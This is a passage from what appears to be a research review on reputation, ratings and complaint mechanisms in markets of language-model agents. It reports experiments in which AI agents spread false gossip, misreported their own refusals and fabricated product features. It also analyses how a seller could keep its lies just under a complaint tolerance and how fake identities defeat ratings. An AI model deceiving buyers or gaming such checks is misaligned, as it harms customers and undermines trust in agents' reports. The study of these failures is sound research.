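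The reward is another reason for caution, because it includes each agent's own reputation. Moving from the worst reputation to the best adds 2 points per round, while exploiting a cooperator gains only 1. Agents could therefore score higher by cooperating even if nobody treated cheats differently.

Wu and Silva also used a game called Harvest, in which ten agents collect apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Agents can temporarily remove one another with a beam. With reputations, agents collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 without. Sharing opinions across the whole group led to the largest and most sustainable harvests, but also the least equal. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone may have targeted agents with bad reputations, leaving them few chances to recover. Sharing opinions only locally kept most of the benefit without the loss of equality.

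Neither game tested whether the shared opinions were accurate. The closest measure is how often agents aimed the beam at someone with a negative reputation, which they did most often when opinions reached everybody. This shows that agents acted on the group's opinion, but that opinion could have been wrong.

Repeated averaging brings opinions together and tends to cancel out independent mistakes. It does not correct a mistake that everyone shares, and it gives too much weight to an agent that never changes its mind. Suppose nine agents repeatedly average their opinions of a tenth agent. Eight correctly start at +1, while a liar always reports −1. If nobody sees any new behaviour, the honest agents' opinion falls to 0.78 after one round and drops below zero after six, because each round counts the liar's accusation again.

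Agents could prevent this by keeping what they saw separate from what they heard and counting each accusation only once. New observations would also bring opinions closer to the truth again. Wu and Silva assumed that agents share their opinions truthfully and left strategic gossip for later work.

### One false accuser among ten customers

Suppose the car seller has ten customers who buy equally often. Nine report truthfully, and the tenth always accuses the seller of lying. Buyers uncover half of all lies, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9.

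If everybody shuns a seller after one accusation, a false-accusation rate of 10% gives an honest seller a 10% chance of ruin in each sale. This raises the discount factor needed for honesty from 0.82 to 0.93, as calculated earlier. A seller whose discount factor is between those values now does better by lying, so one malicious customer is enough to remove that seller's incentive to be honest.

A majority vote protects the seller from false accusations when several agents witness the same sale. If four say that the seller disclosed the fault and one says that it didn't, the accusation fails. A false accusation can succeed only if false accusers make up at least half of the witnesses. But customers usually report on different sales, and nine honest sales don't prove that the seller was honest in the tenth.

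Buyers could instead count reports across sales and refuse a seller only when more than half are accusations. The honest seller is safe, since accusations make up about 10% of its reports. But a dishonest seller could lie in four sales out of five and stay below the limit, because buyers uncover only half of its lies. Lowering the limit to 20% would restrict it to lying in about one sale in five. This would still protect an honest seller with a long record, but one with only a few reports could exceed the limit by chance.

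Weighting each accusation by the source's reputation helps if the accuser is a known liar. Suppose a listener initially sees a 10% chance that the seller lied in a particular sale. Honest customers report correctly, while malicious ones always accuse. If r is the listener's estimate of the chance that the accuser is honest, the chance that the accusation is true becomes

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9(1 − r)).

| Chance that the accuser is honest | Chance that the accusation is true |
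|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Weighting accusations by the accuser's reputation limits the damage from accusers with poor reputations, but an accuser that has built up trust can still do a great deal. Like Sobel's hostile adviser, it can save its lie for a valuable case. The reputations used as weights may also come from gossip, so two accusers can make each other more credible by exchanging praise, and one party may control both.

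Weighting messages is harder in large markets. ALIGN's agents read the entire log, which would soon become too long for a prompt. The researchers suggest retrieving only messages about the current partner, but a buyer also needs messages about the accuser to judge whether the accuser is reliable.

Requiring evidence protects the seller even when liars are the majority, as long as they can't forge the evidence. For example, the customer might have to produce the seller's written description and an inspection report. But some real victims won't have this evidence. If half of the buyers who uncover a lie can prove it, only a quarter of lies have consequences. A lie then costs the seller an average of 0.25 × 27 = 6.75 in later trade, slightly less than the 7 it gains by lying, so lying is profitable again.

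### Lies in the experiments

ALIGN's agents sometimes published false reports without being instructed to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating, although the donor had refused to help. A Qwen agent that had received help reported that its donor had refused, and advised others not to help that donor. The paper gives these as examples but does not report how often false messages occurred.

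The researchers then planted two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The ordinary agents checked reports against each other and against their own experience, and learned to stop helping the attackers. But average earnings can hide the harm to a particular victim, and they don't show how often an honest agent lost help because of a false accusation.

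These attackers were also fairly easy to discredit because they mistreated everyone they met. An accuser that helped every partner and lied only about its rivals would be a harder test. In a separate test, agents gradually stopped helping an agent that always refused to help others. But that agent never wrote messages, so it couldn't damage the reputations of those that punished it.

In another test, donors could publish reports about their own actions alongside the recipient's message. The test measures honesty as the share of rounds in which donors described their action truthfully. The last column below estimates how many refusals donors misreported, assuming they lied only to hide refusals.

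| Model | Donors that helped | Truthful self-reports | Refusals misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | About half |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | Nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2 | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | Nearly all |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 64% |

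The high honesty rates overstate how honest the agents were, because donors that helped had no reason to lie. GPT-4o mini's reports were 91% truthful, but it seems to have lied about nearly every refusal to help. Cooperation was also much lower with self-reports in three models, falling from 69% to zero for Qwen, from 94% to 15% for Llama and from 73% to 22% for Kimi. One Qwen agent wrote in its justification that it expected the recipient to expose its lie, but that later donors might not know whom to believe.

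RepuNet's listeners rated the credibility of gossip, but its researchers planted no false gossip and did not test whether the ratings were accurate. None of the three studies trained a language model to report honestly or to recognize false reports. Training agents on their own earnings might not teach them to report honestly, because in ALIGN's equilibrium an agent earns the same whatever it reports about others. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had a similar problem because they earned nothing for rating others well. A developer could reward reports that later evidence confirms, but would need a way to check them.

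## Ratings and complaints on agent marketplaces

A marketplace can decide whom to believe once for everybody, whereas with gossip each listener has to decide. It does this through a feedback system, which collects ratings or complaints and turns them into a public record. The marketplace can also act on that record, for example by moving a seller down the search results.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, report experiments suggesting that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy could not sustain trade without a feedback system.

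### Four choices behind a score

A platform must decide who may rate, when ratings appear, how to combine them, and how the score affects later sales. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language-model agents. Only an agent that has just bought a car may rate its seller. It compares the car with the listing, then votes up, votes down or abstains. The seller's score is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received, and buyers see it beside the seller's listings.

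Rating straight after the sale works in this market because the simulator reveals each car's true quality at once. On a real marketplace, buyers who left ratings on the day of the sale would not yet have discovered the faulty gearbox.

When buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer who expects a bad rating in return may decide not to complain. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied this kind of reciprocity using feedback patterns on eBay and other platforms, along with laboratory experiments. They found that it distorts ratings and hampers trade, and that changing how feedback flows through the system can make ratings more accurate. A platform could, for instance, hide both ratings until each side has submitted one, so that a seller can't lower its rating in response to a complaint. Software agents could retaliate against every complaint with almost no effort,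 so they may need this protection even more than people do.

Ratings on human platforms also tend to bunch near the top, partly because unhappy customers often say nothing. Suppose a seller cheats one buyer in ten, half of the cheated buyers notice, and half of those complain. The seller still scores 97.5%, barely below one that never cheats.

How the platform combines ratings determines how quickly a seller's score changes. If a seller with 1,000 good ratings cheats its next ten buyers and all of them complain, its lifetime average is still 99%, while its average over the last ten ratings is zero. But the seller can restore that ten-rating average with ten honest sales.

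The platform can then leave buyers to interpret the score or enforce consequences itself. Either way, a bad rating must cost the seller a substantial amount to deter lying. The car seller gains 7 from a lie and, with a discount factor of 0.9, expects 27 from later sales. If each lie brings one permanent bad rating, the rating must reduce later sales by at least 26% to deter the seller. If the rating disappears after ten encounters, only about 17.6 of the 27 is at risk, so the rating must reduce sales by 40% during those encounters. When buyers detect only half of all lies, the required reductions double to 52% and 80%.

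No score deters exit cheating, in which a seller lies in its last sales before leaving. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) pairs thumbs-up ratings with truth warrants, which are stakes on particular claims that a buyer can challenge.

### Buyers that ignore the score

In Karten and colleagues' market, one operator controlled some of the sellers and used them to advertise poor cars as better ones. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the researchers found that ordinary buyers did not systematically use this difference.

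Buyers could still avoid some fraudulent sellers, however. When nine of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, those nine took only 10–17% of the revenue, so something in their scores or listings put buyers off. The scores contained useful information, but many buyers needed a reminder to use it. A prompt that told buyers to check the price and the seller's score against the claimed quality helped further. With six fraudulent sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, it reduced those sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%.

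A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer has even less use for a score. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The agents search, ask questions, make offers and pay, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In a test of whether response order mattered, buyers chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and seldom chose the third.

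If real agents shop this way, an honest seller with an excellent record will lose to a dishonest one that replies faster. The platform would have to use the record earlier, for example by leaving sellers with bad scores out of the search results. Longer lists of results would not replace this filtering, because most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, and showing them more results generally led to worse purchases.

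Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false evidence of quality in their descriptions, such as invented awards and customer reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their payments to the businesses that did this. A feedback system would at least let buyers tell apart reviews the platform collected and reviews the seller wrote.

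Magentic Marketplace does not yet have a reputation system. Bansal and colleagues mention reviews and ratings as possible additions, and their agents did not learn from earlier transactions. Researchers could therefore use the simulator to test reputation, but the existing results concern how agents shop without it. Those results also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

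### A penalty based only on complaints

A buyer who votes in *Agent Bazaar* knows exactly what it bought. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* considers a platform that receives only complaints, some of them mistaken, and never learns which claims were true. In its simulated markets, language-model merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive features, so a merchant could win sales by inventing features.

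The study measures fabrication, the share of merchant-added features that the product's full catalogue record does not support. This is close to deception but not identical, because the measure excludes baseless claims that happen to be true.

Merchants told to be honest still fabricated much of what they added. The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction with four models, under two prompts that put merchants under competitive pressure. Fabrication ranged from 43% to 93% under the first prompt, compared with 82–99% without an honesty instruction, and from 52% to 83% under the second, compared with 65–88%. The most effective wording warned of complaints and a penalty. Under the first prompt, it reduced fabrication to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only to 72% for Llama 3.3 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B.

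However, the pressure prompts conflicted with the honesty instruction. One made beating competitors the merchants' "ONLY objective". The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily interpret as covering the honesty instruction. These results show that a model can follow a conflicting instruction over an honesty instruction. They are weaker evidence of how merchants behave when their owners simply ask them to sell.

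When the researchers offered language-model buyers an honest listing and a version of it padded with invented features, every model chose the padded one at least 80% of the time. The buyers could not check the claims, so they could have avoided being misled only by distrusting listings with more features.

The platform's remedy is to lower a merchant's reputation when too many buyers complain. Reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and merchants see it as a rating out of five stars. A lower reputation brings fewer sales. After each round, reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 and then falls by

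c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform tolerates, c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ sets how much harsher the penalty is for sellers with good reputations. The researchers call this rule CARP.

The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain anyway, and the platform subtracts D from a seller's reputation each round, with no tolerance. If reputation also regains a quarter of its shortfall from the maximum of 1 each round, an honest seller's reputation will settle at 0.8, or four stars out of five. With a tolerance of about 0.075, the value used in the study, a 5% complaint rate does not lower the seller's reputation.

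Small sellers can still exceed the limit through bad luck. A seller with only 20 sales in a round goes over the limit with two mistaken complaints, and the chance of getting at least two is about 26%. With 1,000 sales, mistaken complaints would almost never reach 7.5%. A platform could protect small sellers by allowing them a wider tolerance or by waiting until they had made more sales.

To set the tolerance, the platform needs to know how often satisfied buyers complain. The researchers suggest using the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints as the noise level, then adding a margin. This assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers fabricate, as they did in these experiments, even those with relatively few complaints may be lying, and the tolerance will be too high. The platform can use a smaller group of sellers with even fewer complaints,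 but it would know to do so only if it already suspected that lying was common.

The penalty rises with reputation because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less. The same lie then leads to fewer complaints when a trusted seller tells it, so each complaint has to count for more. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for a complaint above the tolerance is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one whose reputation is zero. The platform never learns which buyers were misled, so it can't estimate λ from complaints and has to make an assumption about how trust affects buyers.

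The main comparison used four models, with 30 merchants competing for five rounds in each of 30 market draws. The table shows how much of its normal sales an honest seller kept under each rule.

| Rule | How it treats complaints | Honest seller's sales kept |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
| Constant penalty | Subtracts the same amount for each one | 91% |
| Moving average | Gives recent ones more weight | 96% |
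| Beta reputation | Averages them over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| CUSUM | Penalizes once the running total of excess complaints crosses a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | Counts each one more heavily as reputation rises | 89% |
| CARP | As above, but ignores complaints up to the tolerance | 100% |

CARP also had the best combined result for all four models, measured as the share of buyers misled plus the sales that honest sellers lost. But the simulator generated complaints using CARP's assumptions, including that scrutiny declines as reputation rises. The other rules were not designed for those assumptions and might compare better on real complaints.

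### Lies that fit under the tolerance

A tolerance for mistaken complaints also leaves room for some lies. Let f be the share of a seller's added claims that it invents, p the chance that a misled buyer complains, and q the chance that a satisfied buyer does. If the seller reaches as many buyers as possible, its expected complaint rate is q + f(p − q). With a margin of m, the tolerance is (1 + m)q. The largest share of invented claims that goes unpunished is therefore

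f = mq/(p − q).

With false complaints at 5% and a margin of 0.5, the answer depends heavily on how often misled buyers complain.

| Misled buyers who complain | Largest unpunished share of invented claims |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or fewer | 100% |

Making the penalty harsher for trusted sellers does not close this gap, because the penalty is still zero below the tolerance. The harsher penalty also assumes that misled buyers complain less often about trusted sellers, which would make the gap wider for those sellers. If 60% of misled buyers complained about a seller with no reputation, a λ of 3.6 would imply that only about 13% complained about one with a perfect reputation. That seller could invent 31% of its added claims without any penalty, and it would also reach the most buyers. Occasional inspections of highly rated sellers would be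 a better safeguard than a steeper penalty.

The models could not exploit the gap this precisely. The researchers told the merchants that there was a tolerance, but not its exact value, and instructed them to stay just below it. The merchants instead fabricated 47–77% of their added claims, and their reputations collapsed. Under CARP, they misled 24–35% of buyers, whereas a perfectly calculated version of the strategy would have misled 2.3%. Under CUSUM, which lets a seller profit until the running total triggers a penalty, they misled 52–71%.

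A more capable merchant that tracked the complaints against it might get much closer to the limit. It would mislead fewer buyers than these clumsy merchants, but its record would look spotless.

### Did the merchants respond to the loss?

A penalty can protect buyers even if a merchant keeps lying, because the merchant loses sales. To test whether the penalty also made merchants more honest, the researchers ran four versions of the market, each with 30 merchants and six rounds. They compared the SPARC note, which was about a merchant's falling score, with a neutral note of about the same length that appeared in the same rounds. The neutral note asked merchants to review how they had organized and worded their listings.

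| Version | Penalty | Note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Baseline |
| B | None | Neutral | Within 4 percentage points of A |
| C | CARP | Neutral | About the same as B |
| D | CARP | SPARC, kept in memory | 17–62 percentage points below B |

The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. Merchants in version C fabricated about as much as those that faced no penalty, even though they could see their ratings and sales, were prompted to maximize long-run sales, and were told that sales depended on reputation.

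The SPARC note reduced fabrication, but it had to stay in the prompt for the reduction to last. In one form, the note appeared only after a round in which the merchant's score fell. Merchants then fabricated less, regained their reputations and started inventing features again. In the form with memory, a version of the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run after the first fall. Fabrication then held steady at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. This was about 60 percentage points lower than in version B for both models. For the two closed models, fabrication was 17 and 34 points lower.

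The researchers interpret this as self-interest, because merchants lied when there was no penalty and mostly stopped when lying reduced their sales. They point out that the note never mentions honesty or fabrication. They also classified the reasons merchants gave for changing their listings. In 62–80% of the reasons given under the penalty, merchants blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim they had added. They almost never gave that reason when there was no penalty.

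But besides reporting a loss, the note includes the claim that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and an order to "Reverse that specific change this round". The version with memory includes an instruction not to bring the change back. A merchant that followed instructions but cared nothing about sales would behave in much the same way. The neutral note contains no such order, so comparing versions C and D cannot separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of being told to undo the last change.

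The merchants' stated reasons are also inconclusive, because a model that only paraphrased the note could easily fall into the category that the researchers treat as evidence of self-interest.

A further test weakens the objection somewhat. The researchers gave other merchants a prompt that explained, in every round, how unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales. Under the penalty, 27–69% of these merchants' stated reasons then linked a loss to their own claims, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With the SPARC note, fabrication fell to 6–31%. Explaining the consequences was therefore not enough. However, the prompt described a general rule, while the SPARC note demanded a particular action at a particular time, so the note's greater effect could still be due to obedience.

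Two more versions of the market would help distinguish the explanations. In the first, the note would report that the merchant's score and sales had fallen, without saying why or what to do. If the merchant then fabricated less, it would be responding to the loss. In the second, merchants whose scores had never fallen would receive the full SPARC note. If their fabrication dropped by a similar amount, that would suggest they were obeying the note.

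The evidence so far suggests that these models did not connect lost sales with their own false claims until they were given a note explaining the connection. Showing sales figures to a deployed agent whose weights no longer change may therefore not be enough to stop it from making false claims. The merchant also has to supply the note, since it is part of the agent's prompt, and the platform might never know if the merchant removed it.

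The note could also mislead an honest merchant into restoring a false claim it had just deleted, if mistaken complaints then lowered its score.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might recognize the connection without help. The experiment also didn't update the models' weights, so it can't show whether merchants would stop fabricating if lost sales lowered their reward during training.

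### Eight ways to run a market

Ratings and complaints punish a seller after it has cheated somebody, but a platform can also make some kinds of cheating impossible. Ng and Shen (2026) compared both approaches in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, using a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents whose prompts described them as self-interested.

Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed. When it received an offer, it could accept, reject, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. The study therefore measures failure to deliver and the agents' earnings, but not lying.

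The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four hostile agents after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, which brought the total to 16 hostile agents out of 34. The hostile agents always kept the goods and delivered nothing. The table shows honest agents' average total earnings.

| Mechanism | How it works | Points per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand over to it | 1,556 |
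| Network rewiring | Agents drop partners and ask for new ones, using public scores | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents have messages and their own trading histories | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents can sign agreements with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everybody sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
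| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to have a case judged | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents spend their own points to punish others | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator. It was free to use, and agents used it for about 58% of trades. The researchers recorded no cheating in the other trades. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation discouraged cheating even when agents did not use it.

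The public score did slightly worse than no formal mechanism, perhaps partly because of its design. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade moved the score a tenth of the way towards 1 for success or 0 for cheating. A hostile newcomer therefore looked as reliable as the best established trader, and its score fell below 0.5 only after it had cheated seven times in a row. The score may also have added little because agents in every version of the market already had a record of their own dealings and could warn one another publicly.

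The complaint system worked poorly because agents seldom used it. The filing fee was 1 point, a successful complaint brought 3 points in compensation, and an invalid one led to a further fine of 2, so complaining was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 60%. Since the judge consulted a log of actual trades, a real victim should have expected to win and gain 2 points overall. Ng and Shen attribute the low use to the fee and the risk of a fine. If they are right, the agents were too cautious, and a platform that relies on complaints should make them free for anyone with a plausible case.

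The ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once. About a third of the gap between the public score and communication alone appeared in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agents arrived. Agents in a later run of mediation earned 14% more than in the first, even though the hostile agents in that run were language models told to sabotage the market. Ng and Shen think those attackers accidentally helped by trading more, but the 14% difference is larger than the gap between mediation and network rewiring, so chance could have affected the ranking.

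Ng and Shen then improved the attackers' instructions over several versions. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. The attackers made tempting offers they did not intend to honour. They also sent private messages that cited a real trade, which the log of trades could confirm, and added an accusation that nobody could check. One message told an agent that a regular partner was saving its best rates for someone else. In the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived, honest agents traded with one another 28.5% less than they had when the hostile agents only cheated.

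Mediation is similarly limited in a market where sellers describe their own goods. A mediator could make sure that a car and the money for it both changed hands, but it would not discover a faulty gearbox unless somebody inspected the car.

### Records that show what was checked

A single score doesn't show how carefully the work was inspected. An agent could earn the same five stars from a buyer who glanced at its work as from an expert who spent a day testing it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping separate records for different kinds of work and noting how each result was checked. The proposal is for software agents, but a car market could likewise separate claims about a car's condition from promises about delivery.

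Their system would save an entry for each completed task, recording the agent, the type of task, the method of checking, the result, and a rank for how informative the check was and how hard it would be to fool. Automatic code analysis ranks lowest, running tests comes next, and review by an expert trying to find faults ranks highest. When a new job arrives, the platform uses only entries for the same type of task and gives more weight to recent results and stronger checks.

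Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two agents competing to check the security of a program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. The second has a success rate of 88% on 50 debugging tasks and 85% on 30 security checks that experts reviewed. If the platform combined all of the second agent's work into one score, that agent would get about 87% and lose to the first. But the second agent would have much better evidence of the skill this job needs, even if the first had also done ten security checks confirmed only by an automatic scanner.

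Dividing a record also leaves less evidence in each part. A success rate of 85% on 30 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. New agents have no record. Chishti and colleagues suggest that they could begin with demonstration tasks, low-risk work or a larger deposit, but leave the right balance as an open question. They also warn that agents could learn to pass familiar tests without doing good work, and that reviewers could collude with the agents they assess. They report no experiment, so the proposal's benefits remain untested.

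Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make a similar proposal for agents that hire other agents. They point out that an agent could inflate a simple success rate by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Their alternative is a collection of signed credentials, each stating that a particular organization or agent vouches for a particular skill. A client looking for a legal translator, for example, would search for that credential and ignore the agent's overall score. (Both proposals would use a blockchain to make records hard to alter.)

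Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a client's private judgement of whether that history is good enough for the task. A good reputation might be enough for a translation but not for access to a bank account. They therefore propose limiting the value of less trusted agents' transactions and overseeing their work more closely. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would automatically withdraw that agent's permissions.

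A limit on transaction size can stop an agent from building a good record on small sales and then lying in a large one. When buyers detect half of all lies, a lie costs the car seller an average of 13.5 in later trade, so a platform could bar the seller from any sale where it would gain more than 13.5 by lying. The platform would need to estimate both the gain and the loss, but it would not need to know whether any particular claim was true.

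Like *AgentReputation*, this proposal describes a design but reports no experiment, and both mainly record whether an agent did its work well. A skilled agent may still misrepresent that work. To judge honesty, a record would have to include both what the agent said about the result and what the check found. For example, an agent that finds four of five security flaws and falsely claims to have tested the whole program has a higher success rate than one that finds three and admits that it tested only half, but only the second agent has been honest with its client.

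## When an agent can discard its identity

A bad record deters an agent only while the agent has to keep it, even if the marketplace checks every claim and publishes every result. To escape the consequences of cheating customers, a car dealer would have to rename the business, find new premises and perhaps evade legal action, but the operator of an AI agent may only need to open another account.

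### What the record belongs to

A selling agent's reputation might belong to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It might instead belong to one deployed instance, a running copy of the model with its own prompt, memory and tools. It could also belong to the account through which that instance trades, or to the person or firm that runs the account and keeps the money.

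| The record belongs to | The operator copies the agent | The developer updates the model | The operator sells the account | Many agents share a base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All copies share it, whatever their prompts | It describes a model no longer in use | It stays with the model | One operator's lies harm every other operator |
| Deployed instance | Somebody must decide which copy keeps it | It covers behaviour that may have changed | It goes to an owner who can rewrite the prompt | Buyers must rediscover a shared flaw in each agent |
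| Account | Every copy can trade on it | Buyers may not notice the change | The new owner gets a record it didn't earn | Buyers must rediscover a shared flaw in each account |
| Person or firm | Every copy's conduct counts towards it | It survives, and the operator answers for the change | It stays with the original owner | The operator may take the blame for the developer's flaw |

The best choice depends on what the record is for. To predict how an agent will behave, a buyer needs to know how the same model has behaved with the same prompt. A firm's record with last year's model may not help much.

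A reputation record deters lying only if it belongs to whoever can change the agent's conduct and would lose money from a bad reputation. For a deployed agent, that is usually the operator, who picks the model, writes the prompt and keeps the profit. Losing customers does not change a deployed model's weights. If a thousand firms used one model and shared its record, each firm would bear only about a thousandth of the damage from its own lies. Akerlof described the same problem in markets where buyers judge every seller by the market average. A marketplace could deter lying and still track how each model and prompt performs by keeping one record per firm and noting in each entry which model and prompt were used.

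Marketplaces usually attach an agent's record to an account, which is easy to sell. A commenter in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering AI agents, objected that a rated agent might not produce the same results after somebody bought it. But being able to sell an account with a good reputation gives an operator a reason to stay honest even in its last transaction, when it would otherwise have no future business to protect. This incentive depends on the reputation keeping its value after the account is sold, and customers who know that accounts are for sale will trust their reputations less.

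### Fresh starts and invented customers

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity to escape its bad ratings and returning under a new one. Sybil identities are many identities run by one party, which can use them to give false ratings that praise itself or accuse its rivals. The party can also use them to defeat a majority vote among witnesses by casting most of the votes.

Suppose buyers treat new sellers as well as established ones. If buyers caught every lie, a fee for new accounts would deter the car seller from lying as long as it was at least 7, the gain from a lie. If they caught half, the fee would have to be at least 14.

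Buyers could instead make new sellers work without profit for a while. With a discount factor of 0.9, the car seller would stay honest if it had to make three unprofitable sales on each new account and buyers caught every lie. If buyers caught only half the lies, it would take seven unprofitable sales. Honest newcomers would have to make these sales too, and would lose 27% of the value of all their future trade with three, or 52% with seven.

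### Newcomers pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; final journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick study whether a community could avoid this cost. Their model concerns cooperation rather than truthfulness. In every round, a large population pairs off at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any player can take a new name for free.

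If players had to keep their names, they could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken the rules in the previous round, and nearly everybody would cooperate. But an offender who can change names freely can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single defection, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everyone, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

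In a more robust arrangement, newcomers always cooperate, but the established players they meet sometimes defect against them. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. In a large population with very few mistakes, an established player has to defect against about 58% of the newcomers it meets. This lowers a newcomer's average first-round payoff from 1 to slightly below zero, which is just low enough that an established player can't gain by defecting and coming back under a new name.

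Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but never disappear, no equilibrium can do substantially better than one in which established players exploit newcomers. Established players must do better than newcomers on average, or players would gain by defecting and starting again under a new identity. Exploitation creates this gap with the least waste because established players gain part of what newcomers lose. Giving newcomers only small jobs at first is less efficient because nobody gains what they miss.

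That result counts against the starter tasks and transaction limits that some designers propose for new agents. But the model assumes every player is equally able to cooperate, and reputation serves only to motivate good conduct. Small jobs also protect buyers from incompetent agents, a benefit the model leaves out.

The total cost depends on turnover. If α is the share of players that leave after each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to

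1 − α/(2 − α).

With 10% turnover, players lose about 5% of what they could have earned, and with 20% they lose 11%. The proof covers turnover only up to 30%. Turnover in a market full of agents created for a single job would be well above that, and newcomers would have no later rounds in which to recover their dues.

### Temptation that grows with reputation

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player gains the same amount by defecting regardless of its record. In a real market, a better record attracts more business, which gives the player more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect.

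The model represents an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity, M, is how much recent evidence supports that rating. Together they determine v, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the simulations, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with an excellent rating but hardly any recent evidence to support it gets little work.

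In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f per unit of volume and decides how much to spend on good service, which improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a restart cost κR and begins again with a poor, thin record. A platform can also require a stake, a deposit the agent forfeits if it steals. The stake equals a share κS of the volume, and tying it up costs the agent a fraction a of the stake each period.

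In this model the market always notices a theft, so the results carry over to lying only where buyers discover the lie.

Gatta and colleagues define temptation as the value of stealing minus the value of staying honest. If the cost of tying up money is proportional to the stake, temptation equals

(θ − κS − f)v − κR + aκSv + βV(restart) − [βV(honest) − c].

The first term is what the agent can steal, minus the stake and the fee it gives up. The agent then pays the restart cost but no longer has to tie up money. V is what it can earn from then on with a given reputation, and β is the discount factor. The last two terms compare its future earnings after starting again with its future earnings after honest work, less the cost c of good service.

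A better reputation raises both v, the amount the agent can steal, and V(honest), the value it would lose by stealing. Either increase can be larger, so a better reputation can strengthen or weaken the incentive to stay honest.

The result is easiest to see when reputation changes very slowly. An honest agent then keeps earning about fv in every period, which is worth fv/(1 − β) in total. Without a stake, temptation increases with reputation if

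θ > f/(1 − β),

that is, if the agent can steal more from each unit of business than it would ever earn in fees on it.

Suppose an agent can steal 80% of the volume it handles, earns a 10% fee and pays 0.2 to restart. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future fees are worth the whole volume, so it stays honest at any level of reputation. With a discount factor of 0.8, they are worth only half the volume, and the restart cost deters the agent only while its volume is small. If a new identity starts with a volume of 0.01, stealing pays once the agent's volume exceeds about 0.65.

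Of two agents with a rating of 0.9, the one with a maturity of 0.2 handles a volume of 0.42 and stays honest, while the one with a maturity of 0.6 handles 0.73 and steals. Customers would normally trust the second agent more because of its longer record. In this example, a platform could prevent the theft by capping each agent's volume at 0.65.

### How large a stake has to be

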